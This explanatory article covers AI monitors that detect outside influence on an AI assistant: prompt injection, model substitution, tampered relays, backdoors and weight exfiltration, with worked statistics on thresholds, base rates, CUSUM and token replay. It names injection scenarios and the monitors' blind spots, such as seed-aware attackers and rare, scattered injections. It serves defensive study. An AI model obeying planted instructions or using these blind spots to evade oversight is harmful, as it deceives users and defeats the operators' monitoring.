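# Using one AI system to detect outside influence on another from its outputs and timing

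## What the monitor sees and what counts as outside influence

Companies now give a lot of work to AI systems whose parts they do not control. Outsiders train the model, run the servers, and write much of the text the system reads, and any of them can change what the system does without the company asking. One way to detect such a change is to have a second AI system, the monitor, observe the first from outside and compare its outputs and how long it takes with a standard of normal behaviour, the reference. A difference too large to be ordinary variation is an anomaly and triggers an alarm. The monitor can be a language model, but a small classifier or a statistical test is sometimes enough.

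Banks look for credit-card fraud in a similar way, from the amounts, places and times of purchases. Onnes (2022) proposed a version for AI in *Monitoring AI systems*. People write down what they expect of a system in its particular workplace, and a monitoring system flags any output that departs from those expectations.

A hypothetical company has an AI assistant that reads staff email, writes code and runs on an outside provider's servers. The assistant gives 1,000,000 responses a month. Outside influence shapes 100 of them, but the company does not know which. A second system, the monitor, checks them all. It can see the assistant's responses, which include replies, summaries and tool calls (the commands the assistant sends to other software). When a response contains a solution to a problem, such as a bug fix or a calculation, the monitor can test it or compare it with other solutions.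 The monitor can also time the assistant.

The company has to define what is inside the system before it can call an influence "outside". *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this for the provider's part with a specification that covers the model and its exact weights (the numbers that training produced), the numerical precision and the settings for generating text. It then tests the hypothesis that the provider followed the specification and any discrepancy is harmless numerical noise against the hypothesis that the provider deviated from it. For the email assistant, the specification also has to include the company's standing instructions and the employee's request. Anything else that changes the assistant's behaviour is outside influence, whether or not anybody intended it.

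Whether a change counts as outside influence depends partly on the contract. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a service may legitimately convert formats, reuse stored responses or switch to a backup model that the customer has accepted. Switching to a backup model without the customer's agreement would count as outside influence.

### Where influence can enter

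The easiest way to influence the assistant is to write to it. For example, someone sends an email containing a command, and the assistant obeys it while reading the inbox. This is a planted instruction, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), web pages, documents and database records can also carry such commands, and the attacker needs no access to the conversation between the user and the assistant.

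*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message instructs it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a summary that looks harmless. In another, a coding agent asked to fix a bug adds a security hole to the code. The contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the rates are closer to an upper bound for a single exchange than to an estimate for ordinary use.

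Messages from another agent can carry outside influence in a similar way. If a planted instruction has already taken control of a supplier's scheduling agent, for example, that agent's requests can pass the influence on to the assistant. Dziemian and colleagues mention earlier research on self-propagating "worms" that spread through networks of agents this way. Whether a planted instruction works seems to depend a lot on the channel it arrives through. In *LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for planted instructions, those in email worked in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, while those in a group chat worked on every model tested.

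The service may also be running the wrong model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model for all requests from replacing it for only some, and gives misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three unofficial resellers with the official services whose models they claimed to offer. On a medical examination, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through each of the resellers. Yet a test of the model's characteristic responses identified it as the right model in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

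The software between the model and the customer can also change the outputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three bugs intermittently degraded the responses of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and obvious syntax errors into code. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes.

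Many developers send requests through a relay or router, a service that forwards them to the model's provider and can read and change everything that passes through it. This is riskier for a coding assistant than for a chatbot. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that a coding assistant's responses contain file edits and shell commands, so a router that alters them can alter the company's code. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays. Nine gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model, and four returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools. Those tool calls did not recur in a second round about two weeks later, and a screening of 3,332 responses found no confirmed cases of injected harmful content.

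A backdoor is the hardest kind of outside influence to place in time. It is behaviour built into the model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so there may be no moment at which the assistant changes. Until the trigger appears, the assistant's responses, solutions and timing can all be ordinary. A backdoor can enter through the supply chain. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts ordinary supply-chain attacks on websites, which insert malicious programs, with attacks through third-party models and components, which modify the model's behaviour.

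| Outside influence | Responses | Solutions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | An action nobody requested, or an omission | Code with an unrequested change | Extra or missing steps |
| Message from another agent | The same, after a message that looks routine | The same | The same |
| Substituted or altered model | Different wording and habits over many responses | Changed accuracy, often most visible on hard problems | Different or less even speed |
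| Tampered or faulty serving software | Stray characters, edited text, forbidden tool calls | Syntax errors, altered commands | Delays from rerouting or retries |
| Backdoor | A change only when the trigger is present | A change only when the trigger is present | Little, unless the trigger changes the length or number of steps |

Most entries in the timing column are inferences. The exception is the entry for resellers, whose response times Zhang and colleagues measured. In 35% of the comparisons, those times varied more than twice as widely as the official service's.

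### Why the same question gets different answers

A monitor that raised an alarm at every difference would be useless, because an uninfluenced assistant also differs from itself. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

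$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent chooses between four next steps, each treated as a single token:

| Next step | Score | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
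| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 selects the first step, and a draw between 0.637 and 0.839 (the sum of the first two probabilities) selects the second. A draw of 0.70 therefore selects the step that escalates the case. At temperature 0.5, the same draw selects the step that looks up the order.

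The software computes these seemingly random draws from a starting number, the sampling seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. If the model, input, settings and arithmetic also match, the output is the same token for token. With a different seed, the agent may pick a different token, and since each token becomes part of the input for the next, the rest of the response can change too. This can alter the agent's actions as well as its wording, and so the results it responds to at the next step.

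At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The text can still change, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the result. At standard precision, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers process several customers' requests together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the software adds numbers. This process need not be random, but one customer cannot know what the others are sending. In one of the company's tests, 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

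Most of the rounding differences are too small to change anything. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can flip the choice of token when the two top scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities varied significantly for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for tokens near 0 or 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) likewise found that the differences clustered at a small number of token positions in tests of OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. A different choice between two near-equal words is therefore weak evidence of outside influence, while a token that the model should almost never produce is much harder to explain by rounding.

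Outputs also vary for ordinary reasons other than sampling and rounding. The assistant's inbox may be different an hour later, a database may have a new row, or a website may fail to load. Honest providers also differ from one another. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) lists temperature, rules for excluding unlikely tokens, penalties on repetition and default instructions among the choices that providers make, usually without documenting them. Timing varies too, because each token has to wait for the one before it. Longer answers therefore usually take longer, and answer length varies from run to run.

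### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Since normal and influenced responses overlap, a monitor will make mistakes, and three figures describe how many. Suppose the company tests its monitor on 1,100 responses whose history it knows. It has influenced 100 of them on purpose and left 1,000 alone. The monitor gives each response a suspicion score, here sorted into three bands (the counts are invented):

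| Suspicion score | Influenced responses | Normal responses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 |
| Medium | 30 | 90 |
| Low | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

If only high scores set off the alarm, the monitor catches 60 of the 100 influenced responses, a detection rate of 60%. It also flags 10 of the 1,000 normal ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold so that medium scores also set off the alarm raises the detection rate to 90% and the false-positive rate to 10%, without any change to the monitor itself.

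The AUC sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen influenced response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of an influenced and a normal response. The influenced response scores higher in 60 × 990 + 30 × 900 = 86,400 of them, and they tie in 60 × 10 + 30 × 90 + 10 × 900 = 12,300. The AUC is therefore (86,400 + 6,150) / 100,000, or about 0.93. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Even with a high AUC, the company cannot predict the number of false alarms from the AUC alone, because that number depends on the threshold it picks and on how rare real cases are.

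Papers use other names for these figures. *API-TAIL* calls the false-positive rate the "false-alarm rate" and the detection rate "power". Zhang and colleagues report a false-negative rate, the share of influenced cases that a test misses, which is one minus the detection rate. They tried two tests on endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) where they knew which model was running. The first test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The second wrongly flagged about 5% and missed about 19%, so comparing only the false-positive rates would have made the two tests look nearly equal.

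Detection rates also depend on what counts as one case. In the table, a case is a single response. When a provider replaces only some of the requests, *API-TAIL* treats the substitution as undetectable in any one response and gives a verdict on a batch, typically of 200. A 90% detection rate per batch is therefore not comparable to a 90% rate per response.

### Changed is different from wrong

The monitor checks whether something has changed or intruded. Whether a response is correct or harmful is a separate question, which AI reviewers reading an assistant's transcripts mostly address. Onnes is firm that people set the expectations and the monitor only identifies output that fails to meet them.

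The two questions can get opposite answers. When Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests to Gemini-2.5-flash using one jailbreak method, the official service scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness and the resellers scored about 0.67. The resellers' responses were anomalous but, by that measure, less harmful. Conversely, the official service for another model, DeepSeek-Chat, answered a question on securities law correctly in one run and wrongly in two, although nothing had interfered with it. A monitor that used the official service as its reference would have had no reason to flag the wrong answers, but a client who relied on them could have been harmed.

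Some outside influence also changes nothing the monitor can compare. Wu and colleagues note that a relay can keep a copy of every message while returning perfect answers. Even when the effect is visible, the monitor has to be looking at the right quantity. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that every method of anomaly detection needs some specification of what counts as a change, and may miss consequences that nobody thought to specify.

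The summary with the missing deadline shows why checking for outside influence is still worthwhile. Every sentence in such a summary can be true and harmless, so a reviewer who sees only that text has nothing to object to. The influence shows in how the summary differs from the one the assistant would have written without the fake marketing email in the inbox.

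## Choosing a standard of comparison and setting the alarm threshold

Nobody has the summary that the assistant would have written without the fake marketing email, so the monitor needs a substitute to compare against. The four main candidates are a trusted copy of the model, the assistant's past behaviour, a rerun of the assistant on altered input, and a different system doing the same task.

| Reference | Access needed | Main cost | Can expose | Tends to miss |
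|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | The model's weights and settings, and trusted machines | Running the copy on each response checked | A substituted or altered model, wrong settings, faulty serving software | Planted instructions and backdoors, which affect the copy too |
| Own past | Responses and times from a period believed to be normal | Storage, and asking test questions repeatedly | Changes since the record began | Anything present from the start |
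| Altered input | Control over what the system reads, and a safe way to repeat its actions | At least one extra run per check | Planted instructions, and backdoors if the alteration removes the trigger | A substituted model, which produces both runs |
| Different system | A second system that can do the task | Running it and sorting out ordinary disagreements | Influence that reaches only one of the systems | Mistakes that both systems make |

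A comparison can't detect an influence that affects both sides in the same way, which explains the last column. A trusted copy that reads the same inbox will probably follow the same planted instruction and leave out the same deadline, so the monitor will find no difference. Rerunning the assistant without the suspicious email would reveal the omission, but not whether the provider had swapped the model, because the wrong model would write both summaries. A company worried about both planted instructions and swapped models therefore needs at least two references.

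The choice of standard often depends on who has access to the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues point out that only someone with the weights can replay a model's responses, which rules out the customers of a closed model. For those who have the weights, the cost is modest, at a few dollars per million tokens by their estimate, and a random sample is enough to reveal a fault that affects every response.

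### Calibrating on normal cases

With any of these references, the monitor turns the comparison into a score that rises with the size of the difference. Calibration means finding out how high the score goes when nothing is wrong, and setting the threshold accordingly:

1. The company lists every combination of hardware and software it accepts and collects responses from each, during a period when it trusts them.
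2. The monitor scores these responses.
3. The company chooses a false-positive rate it can live with and reads the threshold off the sorted scores.
4. It tests the threshold on fresh normal responses, and on responses it has influenced deliberately, to measure the detection rate.

There is an exact rule for the third step, which *Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses to decide which of a model's answers to keep. Sort $n$ normal scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

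$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 normal scores and a target of 1%, that is the 990th score, which leaves nine above it. If the next normal response comes from the same source as the calibration responses, it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The scores do not have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

Under this rule, the company needs at least 9,999 normal cases for a false-positive rate of 0.01%, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list. Researchers often use far fewer. The evaluation of *PVDetector* (2026), a detector of planted instructions and similar attacks, set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using 100 normal queries. With 100 cases and that target, the rule picks the highest score, and the true false-positive rate exceeds 2% in about 13% of samples.

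The company also has to set the threshold before it sees the cases it will judge. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for planted instructions, chose each threshold on the same normal cases it used for measurement, and acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better than they are. *ConformalGuard* (2026) better shows what calibrating in advance can do. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, three classifiers that screen actions had rates of 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.1% on new data of the same kind. Reaching 0.1% lowered the third classifier's detection rate from 88.7% to 56.4%; that classifier was based on GPT-4o. Calibration only moves the threshold, so it cannot help a classifier whose scores separate the cases poorly.

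A threshold set on one kind of data can cause many more false alarms on another. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fixed the thresholds of several detectors and then tested them on harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. One detector that had been almost perfect on data like its training data flagged about a third of these prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so this is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in everyday use. But an assistant that reads a security team's email would encounter a lot of similar text.

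### Why varied normal cases hide small changes

Collecting normal cases from every acceptable set-up prevents false alarms about harmless differences, but it also widens the range of scores that counts as normal. Suppose normal scores run from 0 to 2 on one type of chip and from 0 to 5 on another. A threshold for the pooled scores has to be near 5. A fault that raises the first chip's scores to 4 would be obvious against that chip's own record but would fall below the pooled threshold.

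Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect with a score for how far each token departs from the one a trusted copy would have produced. They pooled normal responses from two types of chip, different ways of dividing the model between chips, and two serving programs. Pooling made little difference for two of their three models but a large difference for the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the provider and the trusted copy were set up identically, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. Once the normal cases included other chips, 10,000 tokens were not enough at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding the second serving program also made it hard to detect a provider who stored the model's working memory at lower precision. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits, a much larger change, remained easy to detect throughout.

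If the monitor knows which set-up produced a response, the company can avoid the problem by calibrating each set-up separately. For everyday use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest the simpler method of keeping one reference set-up, deliberately making a small change to it, and accepting differences up to the size that change produces. With either method, someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. For example, Karvonen and colleagues left the second serving program out of their main pool because it differed from the reference about as much as the lower-precision memory did.

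### One threshold for everything, or one for each case

Some requests produce much more varied answers than others, even on a single set-up. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) studies how this affects a checker that reruns one step of an AI workflow and compares the results with the answer the operator reported. In the main tests, a language model answered factual questions. The checker measured difference as a distance between texts, which is near 0 when their content is nearly the same.

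A threshold of 0.608, calibrated on separate questions, accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when Alimoğlu tested confident false answers to the right question, the checker accepted 26 of 29 with one rerun and 27 with five. The extra reruns didn't help because they only made the estimate of the distance more precise, and the false answers had a median distance of 0.24, well below the threshold.

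The threshold was so loose because it had to accommodate the most variable questions, even though honest reruns were typically only 0.088 apart. Alimoğlu tried a separate threshold for each answer, equal to the mean distance between the reruns plus one standard deviation (a measure of how much the distances vary). Five reruns give ten pairwise distances. If these average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold is 0.13, and a false answer at 0.24 fails. If the question naturally produces answers about 0.30 apart, the same false answer passes.

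This rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best single threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9, even though it was chosen with hindsight. With three reruns instead of five, the new rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. Even with five, zero errors in 15 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 20%. The experiment therefore supports adapting the threshold to each case, but it doesn't show that this particular rule is safe to deploy. Neither threshold could correct for a poor measure of difference. Both accepted a false answer that swapped the order and dates of two Civil War battles, because its measured difference from a correct answer was only 0.115.

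### When influence is rare

A 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones when influence is rare. The email assistant gives 1,000,000 responses a month, and only 100 of them are influenced. A monitor with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal responses, which is 9,999 false alarms. So only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 840 hours a month on them.

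In general, if a share $\pi$ of responses is influenced, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.0001. The table keeps the detection rate at 95%:

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
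| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The false-positive rate must fall to about 0.01% before about half the alarms are real. This estimate is optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally also lowers the detection rate.

Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example was a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches everything and 58% if it catches 70%. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real even with perfect detection. The false-positive rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to soon ignore all of them.

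Published tests of AI monitors can easily hide this problem. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the detectors they then built had an AUC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alarms were real when 2% of sessions were attacks, a rate 200 times that in the email example. Changing the proportion of normal sessions that resembled attacks moved the share of real alarms between 3.9% and 11.7%.

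Checking fewer responses can increase the share of alarms that are real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Suppose 50,000 of the assistant's responses send files, move money or change code, and 80 of the 100 influenced responses are among them. With the original 1% false-positive rate, the monitor catches 76 and raises 499 false alarms, so 13% of alarms are real. However, the other 20 influenced responses go unchecked, and they might include the summary with the missing deadline.

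### Watching continuously

When a threshold is calibrated for one check, the chance of a false alarm rises as checks are added. If the company runs a test with a 1% false-positive rate on each day's fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.99^{365}$, or about 97%. Watching many quantities has the same effect, as Shen and colleagues warn. With 20 independent measures at 1% each, the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 18%. Repeatedly testing the same growing dataset also raises the error rate, because the company stops the first time the result happens to look bad.

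*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence sets off the alarm at any step. This can be far higher than the false-alarm rate for a single step. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector checked each call an agent made for leaks, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% per call. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. Halting the agent at every flag would still have interrupted most episodes.

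Looking repeatedly also has an advantage, because small deviations that mean little on their own can add up. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats the monitoring of a deployed model as a search for the moment its behaviour changes, a problem with a literature going back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The classic tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. If $x_t$ is the score at check $t$, the running total is

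$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the total drift down in normal times, and the zero stops a long quiet period from building up credit against a later change.

Suppose the company measures each day how much the assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions differ from its past answers, in standard deviations above the normal average. It sets $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$:

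| Day | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.4, alarm |

No single day's score is very unusual. If normal scores are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about once every 340 days on average. A test that scored each day separately would need a threshold of about 2.75 to match that false alarm rate, so it would not have raised an alarm at any point in the week.

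CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one if it runs for long enough. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often people check it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) traces such methods to work by Abraham Wald, Herbert Robbins and others on tests whose sample size depends on the data as they arrive.

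*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains one way to build such a test, using bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each observation against the hypothesis that everything is normal. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so expected wealth never rises above 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in this position has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. Setting the alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%.

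Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied this to language-model output to detect a compromised server that leaks secrets, such as the model's weights, through its choice of tokens. A trusted copy replays each response with the same sampling seed and records where the tokens differ. Counting responses with a difference would be nearly useless, because 41% to 87% of normal responses contained at least one, depending on the model. The monitor therefore also checks whether a difference occurred where the copy's top two candidates were far apart, a kind of difference that rounding rarely causes. It averages the evidence from seven cut-offs for "far apart".

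For each cut-off, $A$ is 1 if a response contains such a difference and 0 if it does not, and $q$ is a cautious upper estimate of how often this happens normally. After each response, the monitor multiplies its evidence by

$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses from earlier responses only. Take $q = 0.1$ and, for simplicity, a constant $\lambda = 3$. A response with a wide-gap difference multiplies the evidence by 3.7 and one without multiplies it by 0.7. In normal operation the average factor is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, a fair bet. Five such differences in six responses would take the evidence from 1 to about 485.

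Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 200, which allows a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. They allowed another 0.5% for the chance that calibration had underestimated the normal rates, which limited the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1%. For each of four models, they used 125 normal responses to choose the cut-offs and another 125 to estimate the rates. They then drew 1,000 sequences of 250 responses from a separate test set. When the attacker could not see the sampling seed, the monitor raised the alarm in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It raised no alarms in the normal sequences. An older rule raises the alarm at the first token that is both unlikely under the seed and well down the copy's ranking of candidates. It missed this attack in every sequence, because the attacker used only highly ranked tokens, and it flagged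 every normal sequence. When the attacker knew the seed, the monitor often failed to raise the alarm within 250 responses, particularly on the two models whose normal token choices varied most.

The small calibration sample limits the monitor's sensitivity. Even if a wide-gap difference never occurs in 125 normal responses, the cautious estimate of its normal rate is about 5.6%. An influence that causes wide-gap differences in fewer than 5.6% of responses will therefore tend not to build up evidence. More calibration data would lower that figure, but accumulating evidence will always work better for detecting a lasting change, such as a substituted model, than for detecting 100 planted instructions scattered among a million responses. Each planted instruction adds a little evidence, which thousands of normal responses then cancel.

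The 1% limit also holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software match those of the calibration period, and only if nobody tampered with the server during that period. Prompts change as staff take on new work, and providers update their models for good reasons. Xie advises treating an alarm as a possible sign that the old calibration no longer applies, and suspending its guarantees and rebuilding them if the system has really changed. The company should find out why it changed before collecting new normal cases, or it may calibrate the monitor to accept the influence it was meant to detect.

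## Replaying a system's output on a trusted copy

A company with a trusted copy of the model can check a response strictly by working out which token the model should have produced at each step and comparing it with the token the provider returned. This check, called replay, also needs the recorded input and output, the settings and, unless the temperature is zero, the sampling seed. Replay can reveal a substituted model or faulty serving software, but not a planted instruction, because the instruction is part of the recorded input.

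Rounding differences can make a trusted copy write different text from the original system even with the same input and seed, so checking for an exact match is unreliable. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical runs of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts at temperature zero. For *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, researchers gave OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the responses into a tree that branches wherever identical responses first differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, 5% had two and 0.2% had more. For Llama-3.1-8B on a machine the researchers controlled, 99.8% had a single continuation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics chip (GPU) matched the original token for token.

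Even very rare mismatches add up over a whole response. If each token has a 99.9% chance of matching, independently of the others, a 500-token response matches in full only 61% of the time. After the first mismatch, the two systems are continuing different texts, so comparing the remaining tokens is pointless.

The monitor feeds the copy the prompt and the provider's response together, instead of having the copy write its own text. At every position, the copy computes scores for the next token given the provider's text up to that point, so a mismatch at one position has no effect on the next. This is also faster than generating the response again, because the copy can process all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

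### Scoring the gap between two tokens

Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), which Karvonen and colleagues built on this idea, measures how far each returned token was from being the right choice. It uses a slightly different way of sampling, in which the software adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total, rather than drawing a number between 0 and 1. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and is multiplied by the temperature, each token is picked with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. vLLM, a widely used serving program, samples this way. The seed fixes the noise, so a monitor with the seed can regenerate it.

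Let $z_i$ be the copy's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. The expected token $e$ is the one with the highest $z_i + T g_i$. If the provider returned token $c$, the Token-DiFR score is

$$\text{gap} = (z_e + T g_e) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

The gap is zero when the provider returned the expected token. Suppose the assistant is completing the sentence "The deadline is", there are three candidates, and the temperature is 1:

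| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Monday | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| noon | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 3.2 |

The copy outputs "Monday" because it has the highest total once the noise is added, even though "Friday" has the higher score before the noise. If the provider did everything correctly and returned "Friday", rounding must have shifted the totals for the two words by at least 0.3 relative to each other. For "noon", the shift relative to "Monday" would have to be at least 3.2.

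Rounding usually changes the token only when two totals are nearly tied, so a correct but slightly noisy machine would produce many small gaps over a long response. A few large gaps are harder to explain by rounding. When Llama-3.1-8B ran normally on the same type of chip as the trusted copy, only one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. When its weights were compressed to 4 bits, one in 100 had a gap above 1.04. In a 1,000-token response, the compressed model would therefore produce about ten gaps above 1, while the normal model would usually produce none.

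A single large gap is still not proof, since about one normal token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9. Token-DiFR therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold calibrated on normal responses. It also caps each gap so that one extreme token cannot dominate the average. Without the cap, any token that the copy's settings exclude would have an infinite gap.

### How well the score separates normal from altered models

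Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on Nvidia's H200 chips and the older A100. The models answered 2,000 chat prompts, using up to 512 tokens per answer, which gave hundreds of thousands of tokens for each set-up. When a model was run correctly, usually more than 98% of its tokens matched the expected ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate fell to 97% on the A100 and 95% with a different serving program.

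A high match rate is less reassuring than it sounds. With 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched, and with the wrong seed 76% to 85% did, because at many positions one token is so likely that almost any noise selects it. The monitor learns little from those positions, so it needs a lot of tokens. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | Working memory at 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
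|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The paper's main claim is based on the AUC of 0.9993 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens. The AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977 if only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1% are counted, and it reaches 1 at 1,000 tokens. For the temperature change, this restricted AUC stays at chance even with 10,000 tokens.

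A small temperature change is hard to detect because the gaps it produces are small. Raising the temperature to 1.1 multiplies the noise by 1.1. In the deadline example, the totals become 2.11, 2.49 and −0.78, and "Monday" still has the highest total. When the choice does change, the gap is at most 0.1 times the difference between the two tokens' noise, so it is usually no more than a few tenths. Moving Qwen3-30B-A3B to the older chip causes bigger gaps than that even when nothing is wrong. One token in 100 had a gap above 0.61. The average gap therefore revealed the temperature change reliably only when the provider and the trusted copy had the same set-up.

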